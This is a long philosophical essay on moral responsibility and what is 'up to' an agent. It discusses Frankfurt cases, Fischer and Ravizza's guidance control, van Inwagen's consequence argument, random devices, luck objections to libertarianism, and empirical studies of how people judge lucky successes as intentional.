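In *Agency without Avoidability*, Shabo considers an objection from Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez that would block Frankfurt's strategy at an earlier step. They hold that behaviour counts as an action only if the agent has the power to avoid it. If they are right, someone who could not have done otherwise didn't act at all.

In *Unavoidable Actions*, Capes argues that some actions could be unavoidable, using the example of a mother who runs into a burning house to rescue her two children. She badly wants to go in and has no motive to stay out. She could hold back on purpose only if her motives changed, and Capes supposes that nothing in her circumstances could change them. He then adds a guardian angel who clears toys from her path, so that she can't fail by tripping either.

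Alvarez thinks how the mother acted was up to her, because she would have held back if someone had told her that going in would endanger the children further. Capes thinks this shows only that she had a general ability to hold back, just as a pianist locked in a room without a piano still has a general ability to play. Nobody was there to tell her, so he concludes that running in was not up to her, although she clearly did it. It could still have been up to her on Shepherd's simple reading, which does not require a second option.

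### An avalanche that was coming anyway

An outcome may not be up to the person who produces it for reasons other than ignorance. *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility* (Ravizza, 1994) describes a double agent named Betty who has orders to destroy an enemy base at the foot of a mountain. She packs dynamite into the crevices of a glacier near the top and detonates it. The avalanche crushes the base, as she planned.

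In one version, Betty's commanders doubt her loyalty and have hidden another soldier, Ralph, a little below her, with orders to start the avalanche if she doesn't. In the version called Erosion, the backup is a melting, shifting glacier instead of Ralph. If Betty had not put her dynamite there, falling ice and rock would have started an avalanche that crushed the base at the same moment. Nobody knows this. Ravizza holds that Betty is responsible for the fact that an avalanche crushed the base, because she freely set one off and it did the damage.

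Betty, unlike Jones, knows what her act will do, but she could not have saved the base by staying at home. If an outcome is up to someone only when she can prevent it, then it was not up to Betty whether an avalanche crushed the base.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, distinguish a consequence-particular, which could not have come about by any other causal route, from a consequence-universal, which could. Betty could have prevented the particular, which is the crushing of the base by her avalanche. The dispute is about responsibility for universals, such as the fact that some avalanche crushes the base, which she could not have prevented.

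### The two-stage test

Peter van Inwagen holds that people are responsible for a universal only if they could have prevented it. Robert Heinaman requires much less. On his view, a person is responsible if something she knowingly and intentionally does helps explain why the universal holds. Fischer and Ravizza reject both views and propose an account with separate stages for what happens in the agent and what happens in the world.

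Suppose an agent does A through a certain kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, and A leads to consequence C through a certain kind of process. The whole sequence is responsive if there is some other act, A\*, such that:

1. In some possible situation where the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has a reason to do A\* and does it.
2. If she did A\*, and the same kind of process took place without any triggering event that did not actually occur, C would not happen.

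A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to C. To be responsible, the agent must also meet whatever conditions on knowledge apply, and she must not bring about C solely because she thinks she can't prevent it.

For Betty, A\* could be leaving the dynamite in her bag. She passes the first stage because she deliberates normally and we can imagine her leaving it there if she had learned that a friend was in the base. For the second stage, we imagine that the dynamite stays in the bag and ask what happens to the base. The ice never actually broke loose, so we have to leave its fall out of the imagined situation. The glacier goes on melting, but nothing falls and the base survives, so Betty passes this stage too.

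The second stage is meant to test whether the route by which the base was actually lost depended on what Betty did. It leaves out the icefall because the icefall was not on that route. This may seem like cheating, since the icefall would have happened otherwise, but the stage is not meant to measure what Betty could prevent.

Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of control, which doesn't require alternatives, guidance control. The first stage is easy to pass, because the agent has to respond to a reason in only one possible situation. "Moral responsibility for actions", a chapter of their 1998 book, replaces this weak responsiveness with a moderate kind. The agent must now be better at recognising reasons, but acting on one in a single possible situation is still enough.

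Mele objected with the example of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if his house were on fire, so he passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for responsibility. In *Replies* (2000), they accept that he is responsible for staying in but are not inclined to blame him. They think being responsible makes someone a suitable target for attitudes such as resentment and respect, and that whether anyone should blame or praise him is a separate question. So they can hold someone responsible for an outcome that was not up to her without blaming her for it.

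### A missile already in flight

Fischer and Ravizza contrast cases like Betty's with one in which they deny that the agent is responsible for the outcome. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan is too close to make it miss the city, but she uses a weapon to deflect it onto a less populous part. Joan may be responsible for the missile hitting one district rather than another, but she does not seem responsible for it hitting Washington.

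Like Betty, Joan passes the first stage, since she could have had a reason not to use her weapon. She fails the second because the launch actually happened, so it stays in the imagined situation, and the missile hits Washington whatever she does.

This case counts against Heinaman's view, because Joan's deliberate act helps explain how the missile came to hit the city. It fits van Inwagen's view, which implies that Joan is not responsible because she couldn't prevent the hit. But his view also implies that Betty is not responsible, and neither is an assassin who shoots a mayor on his own initiative when an accomplice's device would otherwise have made him do it. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, the assassin and Betty are responsible and Joan is not, although none of them could have prevented the outcome.

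A defender of van Inwagen can answer that Betty remains responsible for the particular event, her avalanche's crushing of the base. That may be all we mean when we blame or praise her. People seldom distinguish "Betty's destruction of the base" from "the fact that an avalanche destroyed the base", so their first reaction to Erosion may not show which one they hold her responsible for.

### When both causes operate

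Ravizza also describes a version in which a wandering goat knocks a boulder loose just as Betty detonates her dynamite. Either would have been enough to start the avalanche, and both contribute to it. Because the boulder really fell, the second stage would hold its fall fixed, and the base would be lost even if Betty did nothing. She therefore fails the test as it stands, but Ravizza thinks she is at least partly responsible, just as two assassins are when they shoot a president at the same instant without knowing of each other. If each assassin were excused because of the other's shot, nobody would be responsible for the president's death.

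Fischer and Ravizza didn't design their test for such cases. They suggest setting aside the other cause and asking whether the agent's own act belonged to a responsive sequence that was enough to produce the outcome. The revised test would still distinguish Betty from Joan, because Betty's dynamite would have destroyed the base without the goat, while Joan's weapon would have had nothing to deflect if Elizabeth hadn't launched.

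The goat matters to a larger argument of van Inwagen's, which is meant to show that nobody is responsible for anything if the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Let N*p* mean "*p* is true, and nobody is even partly responsible for it". His argument uses this rule:

From N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

For example, suppose nobody is responsible for the fact that a cobra bites John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that he dies that day if it bites him. It seems to follow that nobody is responsible for his dying that day. But in Betty's case, nobody is responsible for the fact that the glacier is eroding, or for the fact that an avalanche crushes the base if the glacier is eroding. If Betty is still responsible for the fact that an avalanche crushes the base, the rule fails.

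A critic could object that the erosion never had any effect, whereas the past and the laws of nature are always at work. The goat example avoids this objection because the goat's boulder does help cause the avalanche. Ravizza admits that intuitions about such cases are tentative and that a little persuasion can sway them either way.

Ted Warfield proposed a stronger rule, which requires *p* to make *q* logically necessary. Stump and Fischer (2000), in *Transfer Principles and Moral Responsibility*, replied with a version of the example in which *p* states the laws of nature and the condition of the world just before the base is hit. Together these guarantee the avalanche, although nothing determined Betty's decision. The description of the world must leave out Betty's own snow, since she would be partly responsible for that. Stump and Fischer disagree with each other about how much the goat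 example proves. Stump is not sure that it defeats van Inwagen's original argument, because van Inwagen's rule may fail only in special cases of this kind.

### Responsible for what was not up to her

If N*p* instead means "*p* is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about it", the rule becomes the one behind the consequence argument. Ravizza says that Frankfurt-type cases do not refute this version. Erosion is not a counterexample to it, because nobody had a choice about the melting glacier or what it would do to the base, and nobody had a choice about whether an avalanche would crush the base. The lack of choice carries over from the glacier to the base, even if Fischer and Ravizza are right that the lack of responsibility does not.

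It follows that if an outcome is up to Betty only when she has the power to prevent it, she can be responsible for an outcome that was not up to her. Unlike the drunk driver, who could have prevented the collision earlier in the evening, Betty could never have saved the base. On Shepherd's simple reading, though, destroying the base may still have been up to her, because she had a plan that reliably achieved it.

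Betty's ignorance of the ice may also matter. Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, accepts that inevitability doesn't normally excuse people, but argues for an exception when the agent knows about the intervener and what the intervener would do. Such an agent might have an excuse even if she acts freely. Fischer and Ravizza already exclude people who act solely because they think the outcome is inevitable, but Levy's exception could also cover someone who had other reasons. If the exception extends to natural causes, Betty might have had an excuse for setting off the avalanche had she known about the ice. Knowing about the poison would have had the opposite effect for Jones, because it would have given him a way to avoid blame and left him no excuse for ignoring it.

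## A button that lights red or green at random

Tom at the keypad and Jones with his poisoned coffee each lacked power over an outcome because they were missing a piece of information, but someone can also know everything relevant and still lack that power. The philosopher John Bishop describes a device with a single button. Pressing it makes either a red or a green light flash, each with a 50 percent chance. Bishop uses the device to sketch an argument about human action, which he attributes to Peter van Inwagen and calls very bad. But he does not dispute its premise that the person who presses the button does not control which light flashes.

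Suppose she presses the button and the red light flashes. She controlled the button, and pressing it produced a red flash, but it was not up to her whether the flash was red. On Shepherd's measure, her control over getting a red flash is 0.5, and her control over getting a flash of some colour is 1. She can also keep both lights dark by not pressing the button.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo describes a similar machine, the Randomizer, which turns on a red or a white light when someone turns a key. He considers it uncontroversial that the person with the key may settle whether a light comes on, but not which one.

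### Why knowledge doesn't help

If the device is truly random, the past and the laws of nature together leave both colours possible. The presser could have the wiring diagram, a record of every earlier flash and a description of every particle in the device, and still be unable to tell which colour would come next. Tom could have learned the code to his door, but the device contains nothing the presser could learn that would settle the colour.

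Tom couldn't tell which of a million situations he was in, and any information about the code would have ruled some of them out. The presser can rule out every past except the actual one and still have two possible futures. Pressing the button gives a red flash in only one of them, so she has no strategy that is sure to produce red.

Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, compares two excuses. Someone who can't fetch a document from a safe may say that he doesn't know the combination, and someone who didn't win a lottery may say that he had no influence over the draw. The first person could have opened the safe if he had known the combination, but the second would have needed a different draw. Van Inwagen contrasts both cases with "untouchable" facts, such as that 317 is prime, which nobody could do anything about with any amount of knowledge or luck. The colour of the flash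 is like the lottery result, because the person pressing the button can get red by luck.

An observer can find it hard to tell whether someone can't choose the colour because the device is random or because she doesn't know how it works. A second device might give red in even-numbered seconds and green in odd-numbered ones. A person who doesn't know this will get red about half the time, just as she would with Bishop's device. Once she learns the rule, she can use a clock to choose her colour. With Bishop's device, she can only press again. Ten presses have a 99.9 percent chance of giving at least one red flash, so it may be up to her whether she sees red in the next minute, even though the colour of each flash is not.

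### Being able to get one or the other

The presser can make a red or green light flash. She can't make the red light flash on request, and she can't make the green one flash on request. This has the same form as Kenny's example of the face-down pack of cards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry (2010) explains why such cases refute the simplest modal analysis of ability, which asks for only one relevant situation in which the person does the thing. Applied to the button, the reasoning is as follows:

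1. The presser can make a red or green light flash. According to the analysis, there is a relevant situation in which she does so.
2. In that situation, a particular light flashes, either the red or the green.
3. If it is the red light, there is a relevant situation in which she makes the red light flash, so according to the analysis she can make it flash. If it is the green light, she can make the green light flash.
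4. So she can make the red light flash, or she can make the green light flash.

Line 4 is false, and the only substantial assumption behind it is the analysis. The analysis commits us to ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B), where ◇ means "it is possible that" and ∨ means "or". This principle holds for possibility but not for ability.

Kenny also objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life without having the ability to hit it. This conflicts with the principle that whatever someone does, she is able to do. A defender of the modal analysis can give up that principle by adopting K, the weakest standard logic of possibility, which does not include it. But the principle about "or" is provable even in K, so adopting K does not help with the cards or the button.

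Mark Brown's requirement that a single act succeed in every relevant situation does help. Pressing the button always produces a flash, but it produces red in some situations and green in others, so Brown's account gives the right answers about both the flash and the colour. Tom's case was harder because the answer depended on whether we counted situations with a different code. Here both colours are compatible with the actual past and device, so there is no good reason to exclude situations with either one.

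In *Agential Free Choice*, Fusco defends a more conservative remedy. She keeps a classical logic for "or" and adds a margin of error, which she thinks is enough to account for Kenny's dart examples. Suppose tiny red and black squares cover a dartboard. A player can hit a red or black square, but her aim isn't precise enough to hit a red one on purpose. A margin of error fits this case because her dart may land slightly to one side of where she aims. The person pressing the button has a different difficulty, since even perfect control over her finger would make no difference to the colour.

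Kenny's point about "or" also doesn't refute the conditional analysis of ability. On David Lewis's account of conditionals, it can be true that a red or green light would flash if she pressed the button, even if it is neither true that the red one would nor true that the green one would.

### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson used a similar observation against van Inwagen's consequence argument. With N*p* again meaning "*p* is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about it", the argument relies on the rule that van Inwagen called beta:

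From N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

McKay and Johnson's target was another rule, agglomeration, which seems at least as safe:

From N*p* and N*q*, infer N(*p* ∧ *q*).

Waldrop's *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency* (2022) presents their counterexample with Sally, who could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails".

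1. Since Sally doesn't toss the coin, it doesn't land heads, so *p* is true. Nobody could have ensured that it landed heads. So N*p* is true.
2. For the same reasons, *q* is true and nobody could have ensured that the coin landed tails. So N*q* is true.
3. "*p* ∧ *q*" means that the coin lands neither heads nor tails. This is true, but Sally could have made it false by tossing the coin, which would then have landed one way or the other. So N(*p* ∧ *q*) is false.

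Agglomeration therefore fails. This matters for the consequence argument because beta leads to agglomeration with the help of one further rule, alpha, which states that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the derivation:

1. It is a truth of logic that *p* → (*q* → (*p* ∧ *q*)).
2. By alpha, N(*p* → (*q* → (*p* ∧ *q*))).
3. From this and N*p*, beta gives N(*q* → (*p* ∧ *q*)).
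4. From this and N*q*, beta gives N(*p* ∧ *q*).

Since line 4 is false of Sally's coin, one of the rules must be wrong. Alpha is unlikely to be the wrong one, because the necessary truth in line 1 is so simple. Beta fails at the last step. Line 3 means that nobody has a choice about the conditional "if the coin doesn't land tails, it lands on neither side". That is true, because only landing heads would have made the conditional false, and Sally couldn't ensure heads. She also had no choice about the coin's not landing tails, but she did have a choice about whether it landed on either side.

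Lampert and Merlussi call the counterexample decisive. Defenders of the consequence argument have responded by changing either the meaning of the operator N or the rule. David Widerker's rule applies only where *p* makes *q* logically necessary. The coin case is not a counterexample to this rule, because a coin that doesn't land tails may still land heads.

Van Inwagen kept beta and redefined N. N*p* is now true only if *p* is true and nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, *p* *might* be false. If Sally had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so N*p* is false and the counterexample fails. Hausmann proves that beta is valid on this definition. The main idea is that if *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then *q* would still be true too.

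This revised sense of choice may rescue the consequence argument, but it is weaker than the sense "up to" requires. It gives Sally a choice about the coin's not landing heads merely because she could have taken a chance on its landing heads. Hausmann admits that the definition is technical and has odd results. For example, a barber who shaves himself counts as able to falsify the statement that 2 + 2 = 5, because that statement is false when he shaves.

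*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample works only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only if we reject conditional excluded middle. Applied to Sally, this principle states that either the coin would have landed heads if she had tossed it, or it would not have. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals includes the principle, and beta is valid on that theory. If the coin would have landed heads, then Sally could have done something that would have made *p* false, so she had a choice about *p*.

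The same principle would make the button more like the locked door. There would be a fact about which light would flash if the presser pressed now. If someone told her it would be the red one, she could press to get red or wait to avoid it. But she could not work out the colour from the past and the laws of nature, because they leave both colours open, and it is hard to see how else she could learn it.

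Waldrop finds a different problem in the definition that Pruss used, which has "would" where van Inwagen's revised one has "might". Tossing the coin gives the agent no more control over which side it lands on, so if she had tossed it, she would still have been unable to make it land heads and unable to make it land tails. But suppose she tosses it and it lands heads. On Lewis's logic of conditionals, if two statements are true, then it is also true that if the first were true, the second would be. So if she tossed the coin, it would land heads, and the definition implies that she was able to make it land heads. If it lands tails, the definition implies that she was able to make it land tails.

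We must therefore give up either this part of Lewis's logic or the definition. Even without this conflict, the definition is a poor guide to what is up to someone, because a red flash doesn't show that the presser had the power to make the light red.

### Is an action like the flash?

Bishop attributes to van Inwagen an argument that extends the example to the act of pressing the button. Suppose a person's reasons for pressing the button gave her only a 50 percent chance of pressing it. If she doesn't control which light flashes because the button causes each flash only with some probability, then by the same reasoning she doesn't control whether she presses it. The conclusion is that no action can have merely probabilistic mental causes.

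Bishop replies that the analogy is false. The flash results from her action, and she controls it only indirectly. Pressing the button is itself an action, and he holds that people exercise direct control whenever they act. Conclusions about a flash with a probabilistic cause may therefore not apply to an action with a probabilistic cause.

Mele asks what the agent is supposed to control directly. When Joe raises his arm, he might directly control the arm's movement or his action of raising it. On the first view, which Mele attributes to Bishop, someone who makes a decision directly controls her coming to have an intention, and the decision is her exercise of that control. It is harder to say whether she also controls which decision she makes. Mele suggests that Bishop could explain such control partly by her ability to decide either way, for reasons that favour each option.

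People can also influence their decisions in advance. Mele imagines Joe gathering information about houses and visiting several before he decides whether to buy or rent. This gives Joe indirect control over what he will decide, whereas the person pressing the button couldn't influence the device by doing research. But even if every action involves direct control, it doesn't follow that every action is free. Mele points out that very young children can act intentionally before they can act freely.

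### The luck objection

Timothy O'Connor grants that an agent whose decision has probabilistic causes exercises some control, but he objects that it is the wrong kind. On the theories he criticises, the agent's beliefs and desires cause her decision, and each option has an objective probability. O'Connor argues that, within the limits these probabilities set, which option she chooses seems to be a matter of chance as far as her direct control goes. He thinks this control is too weak to make her responsible for which possibility came about.

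Mele illustrates the worry with Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game. People in his town bet on whether the toss will happen on time, and a gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob thinks he should keep his promise and tries his best to persuade himself to. At noon, he decides to wait and pretend to search his pockets for the coin. He could have decided at noon to toss the coin at once, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Since his best efforts were the same either way, it may seem that he was just unlucky to make the bad decision.

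O'Connor's solution is agent causation, the view that the agent herself causes her intention, and that this is not just events inside her causing it. Mele doubts that this helps. Suppose Tim causes himself to decide to carry on working. With the same past and laws of nature, he could have caused himself to decide to stop. If it was a matter of luck which decision Bob made, it seems just as much a matter of luck which decision Tim caused. Mele doesn't conclude that undetermined decisions can't be free, and he has proposed an answer that doesn't rely on agent causation.

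Shabo puts the worry without using the words "chance" or "luck". He imagines Clara deciding whether to turn the key on the Randomizer and so accept a bet. She will double her stake if the light is red and lose it if the light is white. Without her knowledge, scientists put a smaller randomising device in her head during a root canal. There is a 50 percent chance that it will activate. If it does, it scrambles the signals in her brain as she deliberates and leaves her equally likely to turn the key or not. If it doesn't, her own deliberation happens to leave the same even odds. Shabo argues as follows:

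1. If the device in her head activates and she chooses to turn the key, her choice is no more up to her than the colour of the light is.
2. The colour of the light is not up to her.
3. So her choice is not up to her when the device activates.
4. Her choice is no more up to her when the device does not activate.
5. So her choice is not up to her then either.

To support this, Shabo adapts a thought experiment by van Inwagen. In Shabo's version, history returns to just before the device might activate and runs forward again, hundreds of times. Clara turns the key in about half of the replays. When the device stays off, the replays in which she turns the key are identical, up to her choice, to those in which she doesn't. Shabo expects anyone watching to lose confidence that her original choice was up to her.

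Unlike a light when it flashes, Clara acts when she chooses, but Shabo answers Bishop that someone can perform an action without having power over which action she performs. Clara also chooses on the basis of her reasons when the device stays off. Shabo answers that this doesn't make it up to her which of her competing reasons she acts on.

There is still an important difference between Clara and the light. If the device in her head stays off, her success rate is close to 1 whether she plans to turn the key or leave it alone, whereas someone who plans to get a red light succeeds half the time. Shepherd's measure begins once the agent has a plan, so chance that operates earlier doesn't lower her score. The luck objection is about that earlier stage, so it has force against someone who thinks Clara must also control which plan she adopts, but much less against someone who thinks it is enough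 that she can carry out either one.

The objection mainly threatens libertarians, who believe that people have free will but wouldn't if the past and the laws of nature determined everything. Shabo argues that libertarians need to explain how an undetermined choice differs from a random flash, and that free will remains a mystery until they do. He doesn't claim to have proved that undetermined choices can never be up to anyone. Van Inwagen accepts that free will is a mystery. He believes that people have it and that some step in the argument against it must be wrong, but he doesn't know which.

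### Settling a matter by acting

Helen Steward gives the absence of determinism a more welcome role. On her view, an agent who acts settles something that was open until then. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, sets out the main argument of her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, some matters are up to the agent.
2. For a matter to be up to an agent when she acts, she must settle it then.
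3. Nobody can settle a matter at a time if something has already settled it.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

Steward intends this to cover cows and spiders as well as people, and absent-minded scratching as well as careful decisions. Clarke suggests a more exact account of what she means by settling. Given the laws of nature, an action settles whether *p* if it guarantees *p* or guarantees not-*p*, and nothing earlier guaranteed either.

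On Steward's account, if nothing earlier guaranteed that the presser would press the button, then by pressing it she settles whether she presses it and whether a light flashes, but not the light's colour. Steward allows that undetermined events, such as an unstable atom emitting a particle, can also settle matters, so an event inside the device settles the colour.

This description assumes that the presser, and not merely a random event in her brain, settles whether she presses. O'Connor and Shabo would ask what justifies that assumption. Steward answers that agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise or not at a given moment even if everything before that moment stays the same.

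Kim Frost has raised a dilemma for the idea of a two-way power. Philosophers usually distinguish powers by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers everything a two-way power is a power to do, the power seems to be an ordinary one-way power. If no single description does, it seems to be just two one-way powers. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) replies that the dilemma depends on Frost's conception of a two-way power, and offers a different one.

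Clarke objects to the argument from settling because "settle" has more than one meaning. Steward partly agrees, allowing that in a row of falling dominoes, the fall of the third may settle whether the fourth falls, even though the initial push had already determined it. But she denies that the third domino settles this *at the time* it falls, and her argument needs only this stricter sense.

Clarke thinks that even "settle at a time" has a sense that is compatible with determinism. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination, talking to knowledgeable people and finally making up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment, he settles whether he believes it. The distant past may have already guaranteed that belief, and so settled the matter in one sense, but he did not settle it in the other sense until he made up his mind. If acting requires only this second kind of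 settling, line 3 of Steward's argument no longer rules out action in a deterministic world.

He finds the same variety in "up to you". He and his wife have agreed that the route of their walks is up to her. He could still refuse to go along, so she may be unable to guarantee that they take the route she picks. When a student asks about a plan of study that the graduate handbook neither requires nor forbids, he may tell her, "It's up to you." It would be strange if this committed him to the view that the student's decision was undetermined.

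These examples show that Steward needs more than our ordinary talk of settling things to prove that people can't act in a deterministic world, though they don't show that people can. Clarke suggests that "up to you" often means that you have certain powers, that you can use them or not, and that the outcome depends on whether you do. Whether a light flashes depends in this way on the person who presses the button, but its colour doesn't. This is true even if something in the distant past determined that she would press it.

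## A killing that depended on chance

Suppose someone presses the button knowing that a red flash would set off a bomb, and wanting it to explode. If the flash is red, she can hardly excuse herself by saying that the colour wasn't up to her. Kittle adapts a similar case from the philosopher Robert Kane. A plant worker who wants to kill his boss hides radioactive material in the boss's office, and before anyone discovers it, the material gives off enough radiation to cause a fatal cancer. Whether it would do so was undetermined, so the worker could not have known in advance that his plan would succeed, however much information he had.

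The worker controlled where the material went, and the material killed his boss. Kittle denies that the killing was up to the worker, because nothing the worker did would reliably bring it about. Kittle still holds him responsible for the killing, and not just for hiding the material, because he intended to kill his boss and did.

Betty, who destroyed the base with her avalanche, could make sure that the base was lost but could not save it. The worker has the other half of a two-way power, since he can make sure that he doesn't kill his boss but can't make sure that he does.

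### Killing and refraining from killing

The worker has a reliable doxastic ability to refrain from killing his boss, because he can leave the material alone and knows that this is enough. His doxastic ability to kill him is weak, because hiding the material only might kill him. Kittle tentatively proposes that someone is able to do A freely if she has:

1. at least a weak doxastic ability to do A; and
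2. a reliable doxastic ability to refrain from doing A.

The two requirements differ in strength because an agent needs a dependable way to avoid blame but doesn't need a dependable way to do harm. Kittle notes that Pereboom and Shabo are not committed to requiring more, since their criteria for a robust alternative concern what the agent could have done instead, not how reliable she was at what she actually did.

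The proposal implies that Tom at the keypad is able to escape freely, because he meets both requirements, even though it isn't up to him whether he escapes. This seems less odd if the code does something different. If Tom hoped to blow up the building, knew that one code in a million would do it, and happened to type that code, he would be responsible for the explosion.

It may seem that if it isn't up to the worker whether he kills his boss, it can't be up to him whether he refrains from killing him. But killing and refraining are not the only possibilities. If he hides the material and his boss survives, he has neither killed him nor refrained from killing him. On Kittle's analysis, the two claims therefore require different pairs of reliable abilities:

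| Up to the worker whether he... | First ability required | Second ability required |
|---|---|---|
| kills his boss | To kill him: the worker lacks this | To refrain from killing him: he has this |
| refrains from killing his boss | To refrain from killing him: he has this | To refrain from refraining: he has this |

The worker "refrains from refraining" by trying to kill his boss, whether or not he succeeds. He can reliably try, so it is up to him whether he refrains, but not whether he kills.

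### Ninety, ten and 0.01 per cent

Kittle doesn't say how likely the boss was to die. If 10,000 workers each did the same thing to a different boss, about 9,000 bosses would die if the chance of death were 90 per cent, about 1,000 if it were 10 per cent, and about one if it were 0.01 per cent.

Whether the killing is up to a worker depends on these odds. On Shepherd's measure, his control over it is 0.9, 0.1 or 0.0001. The first figure may be high enough for the killing to be up to him, but the other two are surely too low. More doses would give him more control, as more flips do for the householder with the worn switch. But if each dose had a 0.01 per cent chance of killing the boss, independently of the others, he would need about 23,000 doses to raise the overall chance to 90 per cent.

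Responsibility doesn't shrink in proportion to the probability of the outcome. If a worker leaves the material in the office hoping to kill his boss, and the boss dies despite the chance being only 1 in 10,000, the worker has still killed him, and the low odds don't excuse him. Low odds matter much more when the agent isn't trying to cause the death. A careful driver runs a tiny risk of killing someone whenever she sets out, and few people would blame her if it happened. But if a worker left the material in the office merely to save himself a walk, knowing that it had a 90 per cent chance of killing his boss, he would clearly be responsible for the death.

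It is less clear how the odds affect whether he kills his boss intentionally. In 1977 Ronald Butler posed a problem that Nadelhoffer's *The Butler Problem Revisited* (2004) quotes. Brown throws a die hoping for a six and gets one. Butler thinks we wouldn't say he threw the six intentionally. But if Brown puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and kills him, Butler thinks we would say he killed Smith intentionally, even though the chance of success is also one in six.

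E. J. Lowe argued that the two cases are so alike that these verdicts are paradoxical. In *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance*, Davies makes the cases even more alike by imagining a game that a player wins by shooting an opponent with such a revolver, but still defends the ordinary verdicts.

High odds may not be enough for intention either. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes a game in which a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. She wins five times out of six, but Kirley thinks winning is still sheer luck and so is not intentional. By the same reasoning, even a worker with a 90 per cent chance of killing his boss would not kill him intentionally, which is hard to accept.

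### The man who doubted his carbon copies

The workers may know their odds exactly, but people often succeed at things they aren't confident they can do. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor believes with any confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is producing ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Many philosophers took this to refute Anscombe's view that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it.

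Michael Thompson and Will Small defend Anscombe by distinguishing two versions of the story. In the first, the man can check the stack and write again on any sheets the first impression missed, so he can know that he is making ten copies even if one attempt won't be enough. In the second, he has only one attempt. They agree that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but deny that he makes them intentionally if he succeeds. Thompson compares his writing to buying a lottery ticket.

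Kirley answers that they have confused a surprise with a fluke. A nervous dancer may be surprised to get a difficult move right, but she gets it right because she knows how to do it. The man with the carbon paper may likewise have an ability he could use again on a similar stack, whereas a lottery winner has none.

Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think Davidson's example invites the lottery comparison because it doesn't make the man's control clear enough. They prefer the example of Albert Pujols, a baseball player who batted .359 in 2003, when the major league average was .263. Pujols failed nearly two times out of three, so even if he believed during a successful swing that he was getting a hit, he usually didn't know it. But he succeeded more often than other players because of his skill, and Shepherd and Carter think he got many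 of those hits intentionally. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is. They are reluctant to extend this to a hole-in-one, which a professional golfer makes about once in 3,000 attempts.

Pujols guides the bat until it meets the ball. The worker can choose the dose and the hiding place with great skill, but he cannot influence what the atoms do after he leaves the office. His success therefore depends on chance in a way that a good batter's doesn't, even if his odds are better than Pujols's.

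Doubt can also affect what is up to someone. Suppose the man with the carbon paper would get ten copies 98 times in 100, but knows only that he might. On Shepherd's measure, making ten copies is up to him, but on Kittle's analysis it isn't, because he has only a weak doxastic ability to make them. Yet if they were copies of a blackmail letter, his doubts would not excuse him. Kittle's condition for acting freely gives this result, since the man knew he might succeed and could have put down his pen.

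### When people call a lucky success intentional

In *Luck and intentional action* (2026), the psychologist Quillien proposes that people call an outcome intentional when they think the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. A desire is a strong cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, and if it would still have produced the outcome in slightly different circumstances. A lucky success fails the second test. In Quillien's three studies, people in the United States rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

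In the first study, 198 people read four stories about a man who fired a rifle and hit his target. He was either an expert or a poor shot whose hand slipped, and he hit either a bull's-eye or his aunt, whom he wanted to kill for her money. On average, people gave the expert 6.65 and the poor shot 5.19 for hitting the target intentionally. Skill made much less difference when the target was the aunt, perhaps partly because a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

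The second study comes closest to the radioactive office. Joan pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths at random. She wants to kill Bill, who is at the end of path eight, and the arrow goes that way and kills him. In a morally neutral story, Sally presses a button that draws a ball at random from a container with many purple balls and a few green ones. She gets a green ball, which wins her a car. Each of the 673 participants read one story and rated either what the agent ultimately wanted or the step that led to it. These were the average ratings:

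| Outcome | The agent did it intentionally | It happened because she wanted it to |
|---|---|---|
| Joan killed Bill | 6.01 | 5.39 |
| The arrow went down path eight | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Sally won the car | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Sally got a green ball | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Bill dies if and only if the arrow goes down path eight, so the chance is one in ten for both. Quillien explains the difference by asking what would have happened if Joan had wanted something else. If she hadn't wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would still have pulled it, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. This explanation doesn't work for Sally. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, but they didn't think her desire was a stronger cause of it.

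The third study tested whether luck matters even after the agent has finished acting. Liz wants a green gumball and presses the button for a container that holds mostly green ones. In some versions she knows what the buttons do, and in others she picks one at random. Sometimes the machine then draws from the mostly purple container by mistake, but Liz always gets a green gumball. The 142 participants rated intention at 4.65 on average when the machine worked properly and 3.14 when it didn't. The fault made more difference when Liz knew what the buttons did, as Quillien had predicted.

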